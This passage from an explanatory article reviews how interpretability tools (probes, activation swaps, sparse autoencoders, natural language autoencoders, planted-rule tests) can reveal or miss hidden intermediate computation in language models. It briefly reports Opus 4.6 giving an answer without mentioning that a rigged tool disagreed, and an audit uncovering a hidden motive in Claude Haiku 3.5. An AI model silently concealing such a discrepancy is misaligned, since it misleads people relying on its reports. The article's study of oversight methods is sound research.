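where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. A linear probe with the weights u + v multiplies each number by 1 and adds the results, so it reads exactly 62. The model hasn't added anything. The probe did the addition, and it would do the same for every pair of numbers that the model stores in this way.

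Probing for other targets helps expose the mistake. The table shows what the best linear probe could read from such a vector if A and B were random whole numbers from 0 to 100.

| Target | Value for 42 and 20 | Readable without any work by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A + B | 62 | Yes, exactly |
| A − B | 22 | Yes, exactly |
| 2A + 3B | 144 | Yes, exactly |
| Whether A + B is even | Even | Right about 75 percent of the time at most |
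| A × B | 840 | Only roughly; the best formula gives 600 |

If a probe reads 22 and 144 as well as it reads 62, there is nothing special about the sum. A stricter test is whether the probe can tell if the sum is even or odd. When A and B have separate codes, including dials, a linear probe's score is one amount that depends on A plus another that depends on B. To be right every time, the score would have to be positive when A and B are both even or both odd, and negative when one is even and the other odd. This is impossible, because for any even and odd value of each number, the scores of the two matching pairs add up to the same total as the scores of the two mixed pairs.

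Probes for products need a careful baseline, because the formula 50A + 50B − 2,500 captures about 85 percent of the variance in A × B over this range without multiplying A by B. A probe that explains 85 percent of the variance is therefore not evidence that the model multiplied, and the researcher has to test whether the probe recovers exact values.

A flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can learn to do the arithmetic itself and still pass every test in the table. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* includes a check for this. At layer 5 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, neural-network probes could read each digit of both numbers being added with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to read the sum's first digit at that layer too. They could read it reliably only in much later layers, so the model itself must have done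 at least part of the addition in between.

Another control is to train the same probe on a network with random parameters. Even random layers mix their inputs, which can make remainders and products partly readable. Only a better result on the trained model counts as evidence that the model learned to compute the value. None of these controls shows that the model uses the value. To show that, a researcher needs a causal swap.

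### When a swap gives the expected answer for the wrong reason

Swaps can also mislead. In the problem 42 + 20 − 15, a swap could move the same vector, 42u + 20v, along u + v until the probe reads 30 instead of 62. This subtracts 16 from each coefficient and leaves 26u + 4v. A model that never forms the sum will then compute 26 + 4 − 15 = 15, the same answer expected from a model that subtracts 15 from a stored 30.

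The researcher can separate the two cases by checking which other values the vector holds. If 62 is readable at a position where 42 and 20 aren't, the probe can't be adding them itself. This particular mistake is somewhat less likely in real models because they also store numbers as dials, and an equal shift along two straight lines doesn't turn the dials to match.

A patching illusion can arise even when the swap leaves the original numbers alone. Suppose the vector holds 62 along a direction p that later layers ignore. Another direction, q, affects the answer but is zero in every ordinary run. If a researcher replaces the vector's component along the diagonal between p and q with the one from a run that holds 30 along p, the values along p and q both fall by 16. The change along q then alters the answer, although the model never uses the value it stores along p.

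Swapping p and q separately tests for this error. In the example, swapping p alone has no effect, and swapping q alone changes nothing because q is zero in both problems. Only swapping the mixture changes the answer. Distributed alignment search, the method that learns which directions to swap, is especially prone to this error because its training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answer.

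However, a swap that includes a direction later layers ignore may still change the right quantity, because a model can store a genuine value across several directions while later layers read only some of them. Brauer and colleagues avoided the problem by transplanting everything at the chosen positions instead of searching for a favourable direction, but their method can't show which part of the transplanted vectors mattered.

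### Random networks and rival circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the scans appeared to show brain regions responding to the people's emotions.

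In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes, both normally trained and with random parameters. In many settings, the autoencoders for the two kinds of model scored similarly on reconstruction and on how well another language model could explain their features. A likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which words it received. An autoencoder trained on such a network could have a clear feature for "42" that reveals nothing about arithmetic.

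Some features may still be meaningful. Heap and colleagues consider the usual scores useful but not sufficient, and recommend routine comparisons with random networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a related control, in which researchers fix part of the autoencoder at random values. If the scores measure real discoveries, a fully trained autoencoder should score clearly higher than one whose feature directions are random.

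Good results on a trained network can be consistent with several explanations. For arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues describe a small set of heuristic neurons, while Baeumel and colleagues describe digit circuits that include more than half of the MLP neurons. Both accounts predict some of the model's behaviour under interventions, but neither experiment can show that its circuit is the only one that would.

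The order of steps is uncertain in the same way, because changing an input number in 42 + 20 − 15 has the same effect on the answer whichever two numbers the model combines first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. This means comparing it with named alternatives and reporting its uncertainty, as well as showing that it fits.

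### Descriptions in plain language

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe a vector in ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns the vector into a description, and a second, shortened copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the trained NLAs' reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the original vectors (an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8).

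An NLA doesn't need a list of possible features or a guess about what to look for, so it is attractive for finding unexpected steps. In one example, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool on a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later returned to that value. Attribution graphs, a separate method that traces the influence of features, also showed features for numbers ending in 91 while the model read the problem.

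The descriptions contain many errors, so the researchers compare them with the results of other tools, look for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and remove single claims to see whether reconstruction gets worse. Removing true claims worsens reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference is too noisy to tell whether a particular claim is true. The researchers also test whether the two copies communicate through a private code in the text. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowers the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

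A causal test starts by editing the description. When Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme a poem with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt the vector from the edited text, and steered the model in the direction of the change. This worked about half the time. They also changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a scoring rule that favoured even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The second test is more convincing because the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

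Good reconstruction alone is much weaker evidence, as *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows for Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main training, both copies learn from Claude's descriptions of text snippets. The experiment compared normal descriptions with deliberately false ones.

| Claude's starting descriptions | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6 |
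| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7 |

The second NLA rebuilt the vectors almost as well while making almost no plausible claims about the text, possibly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token still reached an FVE of 0.67. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a description can contain enough information to recreate a vector without correctly explaining what it does.

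The NLA for Opus 4.6 is more accurate than the one for Qwen2.5-7B, but its errors are concentrated in specific details, which would matter for arithmetic. About 64 percent of its claims about themes (such as "the model is adding numbers") are plausible, compared with 24 percent of its claims about details (such as "the intermediate result is 62"). An NLA also reads only one layer. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, an NLA trained just before the middle of the network revealed the hidden motive, but those trained two thirds of the way up didn't.

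Another objection is that an NLA may reconstruct the text a model has processed instead of describing what the model computed from it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) answers this with models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. When three versions of one model, each with a different secret, processed the same text, an NLA produced different descriptions for each, which the text alone can't explain. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference in activations between such models and their originals, and recovered the secret word in most cases. These tests show that an NLA can detect information in a model that the model doesn't write. But a secret word is easier to find than an intermediate result because it stays the same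 in every conversation.

### When does a tool's silence count?

Secret-word models show how to make a negative result informative. Researchers plant a known computation in a model, run the tool without telling it what to look for, and count how often it succeeds. They also run it on models without the computation to measure false alarms. If p is the probability of a hidden step before the test, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then after the tool finds nothing,

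probability of a hidden step = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose there was a 50 percent chance of a hidden step before the test, and the tool raises false alarms 5 percent of the time. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 10 percent if the tool detects 90 percent of planted steps, but only to 39 percent if it detects 40 percent of them.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough planted test on a small model. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of information. Each version followed a different hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then tried to write down the rule. GPT-4.1 applied GPT-5.1's rule to 90 new cases.

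The table gives results for the versions trained without explanations of their decisions. The last column is GPT-5.1's score for naming the right fields, with penalties for missing and wrong ones.

| Tool output | New decisions predicted (%) | Fields score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 60.2 |
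| Gradients | 77.9 | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 78.4 |

The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable help. Gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input would affect the decision, helped a little, and relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea, helped most. Zhong and colleagues found out why by analysing the tools' scores. The logit lens scores mostly reflected which field a word belonged to and barely reflected whether the rule used that field, because the logit lens measured what the model represented about the input and not what the model did with it.

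GPT-5.1 may have overlooked useful information in some of the outputs, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the autoencoder's scores separated relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance. The rules are also quite unlike arithmetic, because a model can check several fields in parallel without needing to compute a number like 62. These results therefore don't show how often the tools detect intermediate results.

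A comparable test on small models doing arithmetic is hard to find, though researchers have tools for building one. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites Tracr, which compiles a known program into a transformer's parameters, and InterpBench, a set of partly artificial transformers for evaluating interpretability methods. But networks built this way may store values more neatly than a language model does.

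The closest existing results come from small experiments. Merin's swap test succeeded on all five of the six-layer transformers trained to need a value that isn't written out, but at 95 percent confidence, five successes support only a detection rate above about 55 percent. Supporting a rate above 90 percent would take 29 successes in a row. The CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B is in the right size range and does arithmetic, but it is only one model, and its steps are probably unusually easy to read.

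A fuller test could start from Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3-8B, the models used in much of the evidence on short sums. Researchers would train many copies to compute a known intermediate result, along with matched copies that can reach the answer without it. They would need to vary how the copies store the result, for example in one position or several, and in vocabulary directions or elsewhere. They could then run the logit lens, probes and swaps on every copy without knowing which kind it was, and report a detection rate for each tool and storage method.
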